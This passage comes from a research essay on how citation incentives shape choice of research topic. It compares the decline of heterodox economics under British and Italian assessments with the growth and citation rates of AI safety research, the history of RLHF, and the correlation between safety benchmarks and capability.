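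Most heterodox economists therefore seem to have changed department but kept their subject. These are only headcounts, so they can't show whether the people counted in 2012 were the same as those in the 1990s. Some of the fall also comes from how economists were classified. The number of departments submitting to the panel dropped from 38 in 1996 to 28 in 2008, and a heterodox economist whose department stopped submitting would disappear from the first row of the table without changing department.

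Some economists probably did change their work. After 1992, departments began to steer their staff towards certain research areas and journals, and Lee and colleagues report that staff who didn't fit complied, transferred to another department or left the university. They don't say how many complied. Departments' descriptions of their research suggest that mainstream economics narrowed too. Between 2001 and 2008, the number listing labour economics and industrial relations fell from 15 of 33 to 9 of 28, while the number listing macroeconomics rose from 21 to 22. Six departments listed heterodox or Islamic economics in 2001, and none did in 2008.

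Many mainstream economists would reply that the panels were recognising better work. In Lee's 1994 survey, some called heterodox economics inferior, and in 2008 the Royal Economic Society's secretary-general described its practitioners as mediocre. The correlation between core-journal articles and ratings can't settle this dispute, because it would be high whether the panels used the journals as a shortcut or read every paper carefully and agreed with the journals' editors.

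A more serious problem is that Lee and colleagues don't compare Britain with a country that had no national research assessment, or economics with another discipline. Heterodox economics might have declined in Britain even without the RAE, so their counts, though useful, don't establish that assessment caused the decline. Lee was himself a heterodox economist, and the paper is openly partisan, comparing the treatment of heterodox economists to cultural genocide.

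The Research Excellence Framework replaced the RAE in 2014 and told its panels not to use journal rankings. Lee and colleagues predicted that this would make little difference because panel members would still share the same view of good economics. LSE's *The REF's singular focus on excellence limits academic diversity* (2021) reports results from 2014 that fit their account. *An investigation into the role played by research assessment* found that none of the universities created since 1992 submitted to the economics panel in 2014, down from three in 2008. It also found that departments with lower scores were more likely to withdraw from the next round.

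Individual economists may have found it hard to tell what would get them submitted. According to *Measuring research excellence amongst economics lecturers in the UK*, universities submitted only 54% of their economics lecturers in 2014. A simple rule based on working papers and articles in better journals predicted the universities' choices fairly well but left more than half of the variation unexplained. A lecturer who changed topic to please the panel could therefore not have been sure of being submitted.

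### Italian economics

Italy's first national assessment covered research published between 2001 and 2003. Universities chose which publications to submit, so their choices show what they expected the assessors to like. Corsi, D'Ippoliti and Lucidi (2010), in *Pluralism at Risk?*, compared the economics submissions with all the work by economists in Italy listed in EconLit, a large database of economics research. They sorted publications by the subject codes economists use to label their work.

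Quantitative methods made up about 4% of the publications in EconLit but 10% of those submitted. The history of economic thought, a traditional strength of Italian economics, made up 14% of the publications in EconLit but 9% of those submitted, and the share for heterodox economics was about 5% in EconLit and 3% among submissions. Only 361 submissions had subject codes, so the gap for heterodox economics is six or seven publications and could be due to chance. The other two gaps are too large to be due to chance.

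Corsi and her co-authors also report that heterodox economists were 14% of authors in EconLit but only 3.7% of authors with work submitted to the assessment. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because they counted anyone with at least one heterodox publication as heterodox, and most authors had only one publication in the assessment. Someone who wrote both heterodox and other work would usually count as heterodox in EconLit but might not in the assessment. For the same reason, the share of authors fell in every field, including econometrics, where it went from 17.1% to 11.3%.

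These comparisons show universities favouring some topics over others, but they can't show whether researchers responded. Italy's later system for qualifying professors is more informative because it judged individuals. Under a 2010 reform, academics need a national qualification before competing for posts as associate or full professor. Corsi's *Diversity and the Evaluation of Economic Research* describes a study of all economics applicants in 2012 and 2013, 525 for associate professor and 345 for full professor. Slightly under half qualified at each level.

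The citation thresholds that Bartoli and Medvet described applied to the sciences but not to economics. Economists' thresholds counted books, articles and book chapters, and articles in journals officially listed as top journals. The commissions could depart from these thresholds. Men who qualified as full professors had written fewer books, chapters and articles on average than men who did not qualify.

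Corsi, D'Ippoliti and Zacchia (2019), in *Diversity of backgrounds and ideas*, found that candidates who worked in less popular fields or used heterodox methods were less likely to qualify for the top posts, even when their scores on the official indicators were the same. They measured a field's popularity by its share of articles in ten leading journals over the previous decade. For associate professors, D'Ippoliti estimates that each additional ten percentage points of heterodox work in a candidate's publications went with a 6.5-point lower chance of qualifying, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 13 points.

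Candidates with personal connections to the commission seemed to have a six-point advantage. When D'Ippoliti accounted for the breadth of candidates' research, the advantage fell to about three points and was no longer statistically significant. One possible explanation is that commissioners favoured candidates whose work was similar to their own, and that these candidates were also more likely to know them.

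Candidates who worked on unpopular topics were therefore at a disadvantage against others with equal scores, even though nobody was counting citations. The commissioners may have been biased towards familiar work, or may have seen differences in quality that the scores did not reflect. If bias was the cause, replacing citation counts with expert judgement would not have protected these candidates. Corsi, D'Ippoliti and Zacchia (2018), in *A Case Study of Pluralism in Economics*, conclude that heterodox economists were at risk more because of their topics and fields than because of their methods or policy views.

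All this is evidence of selection, but it doesn't show that anyone changed topic to qualify. The candidates' behaviour is also hard to interpret. Fewer than 10% withdrew after learning who would judge them. Corsi suggests that people who expected to fail may never have applied, but also that candidates may have learned little about the criteria from the commissioners' names.

### Raising citations without changing topic

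The Italian authorities intended to change researchers' behaviour. Baccini (2012), in *VQR*, points out that the national evaluation agency openly described its journal rankings as a way to push researchers towards more selective journals. He warns that the effect on research in the history of economic thought could be disastrous.

Researchers can also raise their scores without changing what they study. In 2019 Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich compared Italy with other large research nations from 2000 to 2016, measuring the share of each country's citations that came from within that country. Italy's share rose sharply after the 2010 reform, with no comparable rise in the others. Baccini and colleagues attributed this to researchers citing themselves more often and trading citations with colleagues. We can't tell from national totals which researchers did this, and some may have had innocent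 reasons for citing compatriots more. But the comparison with other countries makes the reform a likely cause, which Lee and colleagues couldn't establish for Britain.

Researchers can add a few citations to their own earlier work in minutes, whereas learning a new topic can take years. If citation-based evaluation mainly leads them to cite themselves more, it will make citation counts less reliable without changing the range of research much. It may even protect unpopular topics slightly, because a small group whose members cite one another generously can keep its citation counts up.

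### Topic choice in other fields

Research on other disciplines hasn't settled whether scientists choose topics mostly for the rewards or mostly because of their social surroundings, identities and past work, according to *Research topic choice* (Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy, 2025), a review of work from economics and sociology. The review also lists open questions, including why certain topics bring greater rewards, what scientists lose by switching topics, and why the motives they report don't match what they do. Because of that mismatch, surveys that only ask researchers whether they chase citations are weak evidence in either direction.

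There is better evidence that recognition draws people to a topic. In *Scientific Prizes and the Extraordinary Growth of Scientific Topics*, Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2020) studied 405 prizes and 11,539 topics the winners had worked on. They matched each topic with five others from the same discipline that had grown similarly over the ten years before the prize but had no associated prize. Ten years after the prize, the prizewinning topics were attracting 37% more new entrants than the matched topics and producing 40% more papers. They also attracted 47% more of their disciplines' most cited scientists.

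Funding doesn't seem to explain the growth. In a subsample of 2,853 topics with grants from the US National Institutes of Health, prizewinning topics received no more money after the prize than before it, yet they outgrew similar topics. Jin and colleagues don't claim that the prizes caused the growth. Prize committees may be good at spotting topics that are about to grow quickly, and matching topics on their past growth can't rule this out. About 40% of the prizewinning topics did not outgrow their matches.

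Of the new entrants, 46% were publishing for the first time, so they had not left another topic. A topic can therefore grow quickly by recruiting beginners, even if established researchers don't switch to it. The entrants had not received the prize, but they may have hoped for citations or prizes of their own, or the prize may have drawn their attention to an interesting problem.

### How far AI safety resembles economics

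The closest parallel to a heterodox economist is an AI safety researcher whose work looks unfamiliar to the people judging it. A hiring committee of machine learning professors might know which conferences it respects but have little idea how to judge work on agent foundations, which researchers often publish on forums. The Italian results suggest that such a candidate could lose out even if the committee ignored citations. A safety researcher who publishes interpretability work at the usual conferences is in a much better position than a Marxian economist was.

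Heterodox and mainstream economists also gave competing answers to many of the same questions, and some mainstream economists thought that heterodox work didn't belong in universities. Capabilities researchers have less reason to see safety research as a failed version of their own subject. No national panel grades AI safety groups and sets their budgets, so a group that works on unfashionable topics doesn't automatically lose its income. The British and Italian studies compare popular with unpopular kinds of economics rather than fast-growing with slow-growing ones, so they can't show whether a topic's growth attracts people.

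Olszewski's point about talent probably carries over to AI safety. Empirical safety research and capabilities research both involve training and testing neural networks, so many people could move between them without learning many new skills. A modest gain in citations might tempt them to switch. Agent foundations requires more specialised mathematics and philosophy, so fewer of its researchers would gain by moving, but the field would lose more from each departure.

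His estimate of the damage doesn't apply to AI safety, because the lowest value a paper can have in his model is zero, so the worst a researcher can do is waste their time. Many safety researchers believe that some capabilities work is harmful. If they are right, someone who moves from safety to capabilities replaces a useful paper with a harmful one, and the loss could be far greater than 3%.

However, AI safety may have more partisans than most fields, since many people enter it because they are worried about AI. Partisans reduce the distortion because they stay on the unpopular topic and provide citations that make it easier for strategic researchers to stay too. If only a quarter of the 1,200 researchers in Olszewski's example were strategic, instead of half, the number leaving the unpopular topic would fall from 100 to 40.

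Counting only economics departments would overstate the decline of heterodox economics, and counting safety researchers only in university computer science departments could likewise make a move to a non-profit look like a decline in the field.

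## How fast AI safety research has grown and how often it is cited

AI safety is a small part of AI research, as heterodox economics was of economics. Heterodox economics was shrinking in British economics departments, but AI safety has recently grown much faster than the rest of AI research, and the average safety paper has more citations than the average AI paper. If growth attracts researchers who want citations, it may now be attracting them to safety. But part of safety's citation lead comes from where its authors work. Research on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, has also grown quickly and has even more citations.

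### The broadest count

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks research on new technologies, has the largest dataset on AI safety research. According to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, researchers published about 45,000 articles related to AI safety between 2018 and 2023. Yearly output roughly quadrupled over that period (a 312% increase), but safety made up only about 2% of AI research. The average safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article.

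These figures depend on a very broad definition of AI safety research. ETO counts research on making AI systems do what their designers intend, with few harmful side effects in real-world use. This includes robustness, explainability and bias as well as alignment with human values, but excludes most work on privacy and any work that only makes AI more accurate or efficient. The prominent clusters of safety research that ETO identified in an earlier edition included data poisoning, algorithmic fairness and gender bias. Many people in the safety community would put much of this outside their field, so the average of 28 citations is a poor guide to how often a paper on, say, scalable oversight is cited.

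To apply the definition to millions of articles, ETO's staff first labelled a sample by hand. They then chose simple rules, such as keyword matching, whose matches were correct at least 74% of the time. ETO used these rules to label a larger set of articles and trained a classifier on that set. ETO describes its figures as estimates, and they cover only research in English.

Safety's citation lead looks smaller than it did a year earlier, but it isn't safe to treat differences between ETO's editions as a trend. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, which covered 2017 to 2022, found about 30,000 safety articles, growth of 315%, and 33 citations per article, against 16 for AI overall. Some decline in safety's average was likely after that, because output jumped in 2023 and new articles have had little time to collect citations. ETO also seems to have revised its data between editions.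 Its 2018–2023 figures imply about 13,500 safety articles with an American author, while its 2019–2024 figures list only 11,829, even though the later period should have had more.

ETO's 2019–2024 data include 11,829 American safety articles, 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. The same calculation for all AI articles gives about 1.85 million, so safety's share is now about 3%. In all nine countries that appear in both sets of figures, safety articles were cited more on average than AI articles overall, by margins ranging from about 11% in Britain to 94% in Japan.

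### Growth at the main conferences

AI safety research has grown much faster under a narrower definition. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine learning conferences. The model assigned each paper to a single subject class based on its title and abstract. The safety class covers misalignment and the risks of the most advanced models, but excludes explainability and fairness, which ETO counts as safety.

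| Year | Safety papers | All other papers | Safety's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,692 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,643 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,643 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,950 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,518 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,535 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 11,505 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 10,980 | 8.3% |

These totals allow a growth ratio like the one Sjögårde and Didegah used, with 2024–2026 as the later period and 2021–2023 as the earlier one. For safety papers it is

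(370 + 744 + 999) / (31 + 48 + 101) = 2,113 / 180 ≈ 11.7

and for all other papers it is

31,020 / 16,111 ≈ 1.9

Both ratios are too low because the data doesn't include NeurIPS 2026. Comparing 2023–2025 with 2020–2022, which are all complete years, gives ratios of 11.6 and 2.0, so the missing conference doesn't explain the gap between them.

Silva and Oduro's count of 69,290 papers from ten conferences, including some on language processing and AI ethics, shows much the same thing. Safety rose from 34 papers in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of the total. In their figures, the number of safety papers grew by a factor of 12.6 between 2020–2022 and 2023–2025, while the number of other papers grew by a factor of 1.8. This confirmation is only partly independent, since 59% of their papers come from the same three conferences and they used a model from the same developer to label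 papers. They did check the labels against a second developer's model, which agreed 98% of the time on whether a paper belonged to safety or ethics or to neither. Across the labels they tested, a human reviewer sided with the original model in 73% of the disagreements.

The safety ratio is sensitive to errors in counting papers from the early years, when there were few. If the model missed 60 safety papers from 2021–2023, perhaps because authors described such work differently then, the ratio would fall from 11.7 to 8.8. That would still be far above the ratio for other papers, so such errors are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

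*How much of ML research is about AI safety* also warns that conference papers leave out much of safety research, including preprints, reports and blog posts. Some of the growth could therefore come from safety researchers who used to post their work online and now submit it to conferences. The totals are a better measure of safety's place in mainstream machine learning than of the size of the whole safety field.

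### Whether growth now draws people into safety

In the eight disciplines that Sjögårde and Didegah studied, the average topic had a growth ratio between 1.1 and 1.6. A ratio of 11.7 is so far outside that range that we can't use their estimates to predict the number of extra citations. AI safety is also several topics rather than one, and they have grown at different rates.

If later safety papers cited earlier safety papers as often as other papers cited one another, growth alone would have given the safety papers of 2021–2023 about six times as many citations per paper as other papers (11.7 ÷ 1.9). ETO's data show a much smaller lead. ETO's broader category has grown more slowly, and safety papers also cite many general machine learning papers, which spreads the benefit of safety's growth across the whole field.

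Someone who joins now will benefit only if safety keeps growing. Another 11.7-fold rise is very unlikely, because it would mean about 24,800 safety papers in 2027–2029, three-quarters as many as these conferences accepted on all topics in 2024–2026. Growth has already slowed, with the number of safety papers rising 3.7-fold in 2024 and 2.0-fold in 2025. But even at a much lower rate, safety could still grow faster than most of machine learning for several years.

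Most of the new safety papers come from outside the dedicated safety community. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* searched papers for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. It found a link for five of the nine safety papers in 2019, but for only 150 of the 954 it could check in 2026. The search missed some links, including an estimated 10% of those to organisations, but far too few to change this conclusion. Many machine learning researchers who publish at these conferences therefore seem to have taken up safety, whereas critics of citation incentives fear that safety researchers will move to capabilities topics.

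We don't know how many researchers entered the field for the citations. Over the same years, language models became much more capable and widely used, which gave researchers new reasons to worry about them and new systems to study. Some researchers may also have started describing their existing interests as safety research. For instance, someone who used to attack image classifiers can use similar skills to attack a chatbot's safeguards, and would then count as having entered the field.

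Corm, a former quantitative trader new to the field, used Claude to catalogue nearly 4,000 papers for *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*. Corm concluded that most were not substantive, and that their authors wanted novel papers that other academics would cite, and the jobs that follow. This is an outsider's impression, and the catalogue doesn't measure authors' motives. If it is right, though, citation incentives can enlarge a safety field without doing much to reduce danger, and the number of people entering the field would be a poor measure of whether those incentives help. A few agendas, such as interpretability, also account for most safety papers, so the new arrivals are unevenly spread and a researcher in a small agenda may benefit little from them.

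### Where the authors work

Higher citation counts for safety papers don't show that a given researcher would be cited more for choosing safety. Safety researchers may be people whose papers would be cited often on any subject.

Country is one example. American authors contributed to 21% of safety articles but only 14% of AI articles, and American papers tend to have more citations than average. Across the nine countries in both sets of ETO data, safety articles averaged 38 citations and AI articles 24. If AI research had the same mix of countries as safety research, its average would be about 27. The mix of countries therefore accounts for roughly a quarter of the gap. (An article with authors in two countries counts twice in these averages.)

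Citation counts vary more by employer. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. It splits the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. Company papers averaged 78 citations and university papers 22. OpenAI's papers averaged 278 and New York University's 17.

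Safety and reliability made up about 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. Even if these papers had as many citations as others from the same kind of institution, they would average about 12% more citations overall, because company papers are cited more and companies wrote a larger share of these papers than of the rest.

Strauss and colleagues also ran a regression that accounted for a paper's safety category. Company papers had about a 9% chance of being among the most cited 1%, compared with no more than 1–2% for university papers. They reported only the effect of working at a company, so their results don't show whether safety papers were more or less likely to be among the most cited than other papers from the same kind of institution.

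A single paper can also change these averages a great deal. The data omit an OpenAI paper on training language models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations. After the division of credit, OpenAI's 64 papers had 17,709 citations in total. Adding the missing paper would raise the company's average from 278 to about 470.

Papers with industry funding also tend to have more citations. Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, studied 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences between 2018 and 2022 and grouped them by the funding their authors acknowledged. Papers with industry funding averaged 304 citations, against 171 for papers with only public or non-profit funding and 49 for papers with no acknowledged funding. The medians were much lower, at 86, 44 and 10.

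Companies may pick researchers who were already likely to be well cited, and they can also provide computing power, data and publicity. Gnewuch and colleagues can't separate these explanations. They found a weak correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations, which they interpret as funding accounting for 13.3% of the variation. The correct figure is the square of the correlation, less than 2%. Funding type therefore predicts an individual paper's citations poorly, even though average citations differ greatly between funding types.

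If a researcher moves from a university safety group to a company's capabilities team and their citations then rise sharply, much of the rise could come from the employer's resources and reputation rather than the change of topic. A move to the same company's safety team might have brought a similar gain.

Worldwide, AI safety articles average more citations than AI articles overall, but this doesn't seem to hold at every employer. In ETO's data, Meta's AI articles averaged 112 citations and its safety articles 71. Safety articles also had lower averages at Microsoft, IBM, Nvidia and Baidu, but higher ones at Amazon, Tencent, Alibaba, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Some of these averages come from fewer than 100 articles, so one or two very highly cited papers could reverse the comparison.

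### Highly cited papers and language models

The next table covers articles from 2019–2024 with at least one American author, which removes most of the effect of country. "Top-cited" articles are the 10% most cited worldwide in their topic and year. The last column is calculated from ETO's other figures.

| Topic | Growth in US output | Average citations | Average if top-cited | Average for the rest |
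|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large language models | 288% | 80.3 | 426.1 | 22.9 |
| AI safety | 66% | 48.1 | 235.3 | 17.9 |
| Natural language processing | 17% | 42.7 | 193.0 | 11.0 |
| All AI | 35% | 33.9 | 152.6 | 10.5 |

About 14% of the American safety articles were top-cited, and these received 68% of the citations, so a typical safety article has far fewer than the average of 48. The remaining articles still averaged 17.9 citations, compared with 10.5 for AI overall, so safety's lead doesn't come only from the top-cited articles. Citations may be uneven among the remaining articles too, and ETO doesn't publish medians.

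"All AI" is arguably the wrong comparison because it includes many slow-growing or poorly cited subjects that a safety researcher would have no reason to join. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* found clear differences even among major subfields, with computer vision having the most academic influence. Many safety researchers would find work on language models more tempting. According to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, researchers published more than 130,000 articles on language models between 2019 and 2024, and output grew by 886%.

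In ETO's data, language model articles had more citations than safety articles in seven of the eight countries that appear in both lists, with Japan the exception. Language model research also grew faster than safety research in all of these countries except India. At Carnegie Mellon University, which is among the largest producers of both kinds of research, language model articles averaged 107 citations and safety articles 90.

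These comparisons support the original worry better than the comparison with all AI does. But the language model category includes research on the models' uses and dangers as well as their capabilities, and an article on language model safety can count in both rows. Some of the difference could therefore come from highly cited safety papers.

The table only loosely supports the idea that growth brings citations. Language models rank first in both growth and citations, and safety ranks second in both, but American work on natural language processing in ETO's data grew more slowly than AI as a whole and had more citations. The table has only four categories, which overlap, and it doesn't control for differences between authors, so the pattern is weak evidence about whether growth itself brings citations.

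Citations may also influence what safety researchers do without moving them out of safety. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* (2026) examined 521 papers and posts from annual reviews of the field, and used a language model to score how much each main result depended on advanced AI. More capable models had materially strengthened the work in 33% of the scored items, and in 48% of the top quarter by citations per year. The share of results that strictly needed the most advanced models was also higher in the top quarter, at 7.3% compared with 2.7% of all scored items.

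Frontier companies contributed to 36% of the items with known affiliations and 52% of the highly cited ones, so employer could partly explain this result. The result also concerns which models researchers used, not whether their work made models more capable. Still, all 43 theory papers scored at the low end for dependence on advanced AI, so the result suggests that a safety researcher who wants citations has some reason to prefer experiments on the latest models to theory.

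### A comparison nobody has made

No published study appears to have compared safety papers with capabilities papers by the same authors from the same conference and year. Strauss and colleagues come closest, but they compared institutions rather than individuals and reported no separate result for safety.

Most of the data for such a study are already public. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* released its classification of every paper and suggested studying citation networks next. Someone could add citation counts and find authors who had both a safety paper and a capabilities paper at the same conference. Comparing each author's two papers would largely remove differences in reputation and employer, and both papers would have had the same time to collect citations.

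Authors might still put more effort into one of the papers, or have different co-authors and funding for each. The result would also depend on which capabilities papers are chosen, since safety would probably look more rewarding compared with all other machine learning than with language model research. Authors who publish on both subjects may be unusually adaptable, so the result might not apply to specialists in agent foundations.

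## Training on human feedback, a safety topic that capabilities research took up

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Researchers worried about AI safety developed the modern version, and AI companies now use it to make their chatbots helpful. RLHF is probably the strongest case of safety work earning citations for its value to capabilities. But its pioneers seem to have chosen it for reasons other than citations, and ChatGPT came out too soon after the most cited paper to tell what attracted later researchers.

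### How the method works

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to get as much reward as it can. The reward is a number, usually from a formula that a programmer has written. This works well for games that keep score, but it is hard to write a formula for scrambling an egg, and a system with a poor formula may get a high reward without doing what anyone wanted. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the formula with people's choices. Their method has three parts, which run at the same time:

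1. A person watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
2. A separate neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each clip a score.
3. The system trains by ordinary reinforcement learning, using the reward model's scores as its reward.

If the reward model gives two clips the scores A and B, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

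e^A / (e^A + e^B)

If two clips have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises a clip's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made more probable. The trained model can then score any number of new clips, so people had to judge less than 1% of the system's behaviour. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of human feedback.

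Christiano and colleagues used the same basic approach as studies from 2012 and 2014, and their main contribution was to make it work with deep learning on much harder tasks. They hoped to address the concern that AI systems' objectives might not match human values. They also wrote that removing the need for a well-specified reward could greatly expand the impact of reinforcement learning. RLHF was therefore promising for capabilities from the start, and it counts as a safety topic mainly because of its developers' aims.

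### From simulated robots to chatbots

A team at OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, began adapting the method to language models and finished its first project in 2019. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues then applied it to GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). GPT-3 had learned to predict the next piece of text on web pages, which is different from doing what a user asks.

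Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors and first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers that contractors had written, using about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked the model's answers to 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, the researchers trained the language model on 31,000 prompts, using the reward model's scores for its answers.

Contractors preferred the new model's answers to those of a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred a version less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size to the full GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, the new models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. They produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when told to be respectful, but did no better on tests of bias. The same training made the model more useful to customers and, on several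 measures, safer.

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, eight months after the paper. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), all the leading AI companies now use RLHF.

### Citations from outside safety

Zavrel (2023), in *Must read*, ranked AI papers by their Google Scholar citations in early March 2023. Ouyang and colleagues' paper was not among his top five from 2022, the fifth of which had 452 citations. In May 2026 one website listed the paper with 19,484 citations. A month earlier another site, apparently using a different database, listed only 4,260. These counts differ too much to calculate a reliable growth rate, but even the lower one is more than nine times 452.

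Paper Digest (2026), which ranks papers by citations in other papers and in patents, placed the 2022 paper first among papers from NeurIPS 2022. It placed the original 2017 paper 15th among those from NeurIPS 2017 (Paper Digest, *Certificate of Recognition*, 2026).

The size of the capabilities community helps explain such totals. The three main machine learning conferences accepted 101 safety papers and 6,518 others in 2023, according to *How much of ML research is about AI safety*. If a fifth of the safety papers cite a method, it gets about 20 citations, and if just 2% of the other papers cite it too, it gets another 130. A paper on agent foundations that is no use to machine learning engineers can only get citations from the safety papers.

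This advantage doesn't depend on growth. When capabilities researchers adopt a safety method, citations from a large field go to the few papers on that method.

Other researchers were already building on the method before ChatGPT. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for reinforcement learning from preferences, uses Christiano and colleagues' formula for predicting people's choices. After ChatGPT, citations came from more distant fields. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023), for example, explains Ouyang and colleagues' method to readers interested in computer security. Measuring the share of all citations that come from outside safety would require classifying the citing papers.

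A safety researcher who wants citations therefore has a reason to choose problems with commercial uses. Researchers can do this without changing employer or job title, so this kind of move towards capabilities is hard to detect. But RLHF's success may also attract people to safety. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a web page that encourages capabilities researchers to consider alignment, uses RLHF as its main example of alignment work that improves capabilities. It also advertises plenty of room for new ideas and papers.

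### Whether the research helped safety

Christiano (2023) defended the work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, two months after ChatGPT's release. He argued that researchers needed a basic method that worked before they could make much progress on harder problems, such as supervising AI on tasks that people can't judge well. Several proposals for such supervision, including debate between AI systems, also involve learning a reward from human judgements.

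Christiano thought the harm from speeding up AI was small, because companies would have developed RLHF anyway and could have done nearly as well by training models to imitate good answers. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one reader objected that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment. Christiano attributed ChatGPT's success mostly to its free, convenient chat interface and to the fact that the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become.

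Christiano and the commenter came closer to agreeing once the commenter explained that total AI investment in 2023 might be $200–500 billion, which made the extra $10 billion an increase of 2–5%. Christiano said he would probably accept that. He guessed that ChatGPT's release had brought powerful AI forward by 1 to 4 weeks, while the commenter guessed 8 to 16. The commenter credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, or at least 4 to 8 weeks. All these figures are guesses that neither side could check.

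In Ouyang and colleagues' tests, contractors preferred the RLHF model to one trained only to imitate written answers about 73% of the time. This considerable improvement is some evidence against Christiano's view that imitation would have worked nearly as well, but it doesn't show how many customers a chatbot without RLHF would have lost. The commenters discussed two later OpenAI models, one trained with RLHF and the other by imitating highly rated answers. Christiano had seen comparisons suggesting a modest difference, but others noted that the two models might also have had different training data.

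Another commenter argued that safety researchers had achieved nothing by developing RLHF if others would have developed it anyway, and had done harm by advancing capabilities if not. Christiano replied that when and how people develop a technology matters, even if it is bound to arrive, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. This is a fair reply, but his first point also applies to the harm, because an inevitable gain in capabilities can still be dangerous if it comes before people are ready.

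The benefits are also in doubt. *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) calls the technique "woefully insufficient" for making AI safe and ethical. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* notes that attackers can remove its safeguards fairly easily, for instance by training the model further. Christiano doesn't claim that RLHF is enough, and defends it largely for the research it made possible. He conceded that most of this follow-up research had not worked well on models as weak as GPT-3, so safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF while working on something else. This seems to be the strongest argument against him, because it reduces the benefit of starting early without reducing the harm.

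Citation counts can't help settle the dispute, because a paper that uses RLHF to make a model refuse dangerous requests adds one citation, the same as a paper that uses it to make a model better at writing advertisements.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

Capability gains can also look like safety progress on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely scores on safety benchmarks follow general capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika, who worked on the paper, had earlier urged safety researchers to report how their methods affect ordinary performance.

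Ren and colleagues gathered the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. They used this combination, which captured about 71% of the variation in the scores, as each model's capabilities score.

They then calculated the rank correlation between the capabilities score and each safety benchmark, reversing scales where necessary so that a higher score meant a safer model. A correlation of 100% means the two measures rank the models in the same order, and −100% means they rank them in opposite orders. Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40% as low. The table gives some of their results.

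| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages correctly | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Wins users' votes against other models | 62.1% |
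| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to defeat its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks examined were closely correlated with capability. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena are the most relevant to RLHF, since they measure how well a model satisfies human preferences, which is what RLHF trains it to do. MT-Bench scores had a 79.8% correlation with training compute, so a company could improve its "alignment" score just by training a larger model. Other benchmarks correlated negatively with capability, which suggests that capabilities research is less able to replace safety research on those problems, because greater capability tends to make them worse.

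These correlations are across different models, so they don't show that a safety technique makes a given model more capable. Researchers can still test a technique on a benchmark that correlates with capabilities if they apply the technique to one model and compare its scores before and after. Ren and colleagues accept this, but say that researchers often ignore such rules once a benchmark becomes popular.

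The lower correlations are also imprecise because they are based on only 26 models. The true figure for Discrim-Eval could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 65%. The models are now old, and the correlations may have changed. Ren and colleagues suggest that some older tests of resistance to misleading inputs once measured something distinct from general capability but had come to correlate with it.

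Ren and colleagues' study also suggests that counts of safety papers may include capabilities work. They argue that people tend to accept work as safety research if it comes from a safety team or a famous safety researcher, and that some researchers describe capabilities work as safety to appeal to funders. They also say researchers increasingly use "scalable oversight" for work that makes models better at mathematics. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* classified papers by their titles and abstracts, so it could have counted some of this work as safety. The field could then shift towards capabilities while the number of papers counted as safety kept rising. But the motives Ren and colleagues describe are funding and public image, so their study is not evidence that citations cause such a shift.

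### What drew researchers to RLHF

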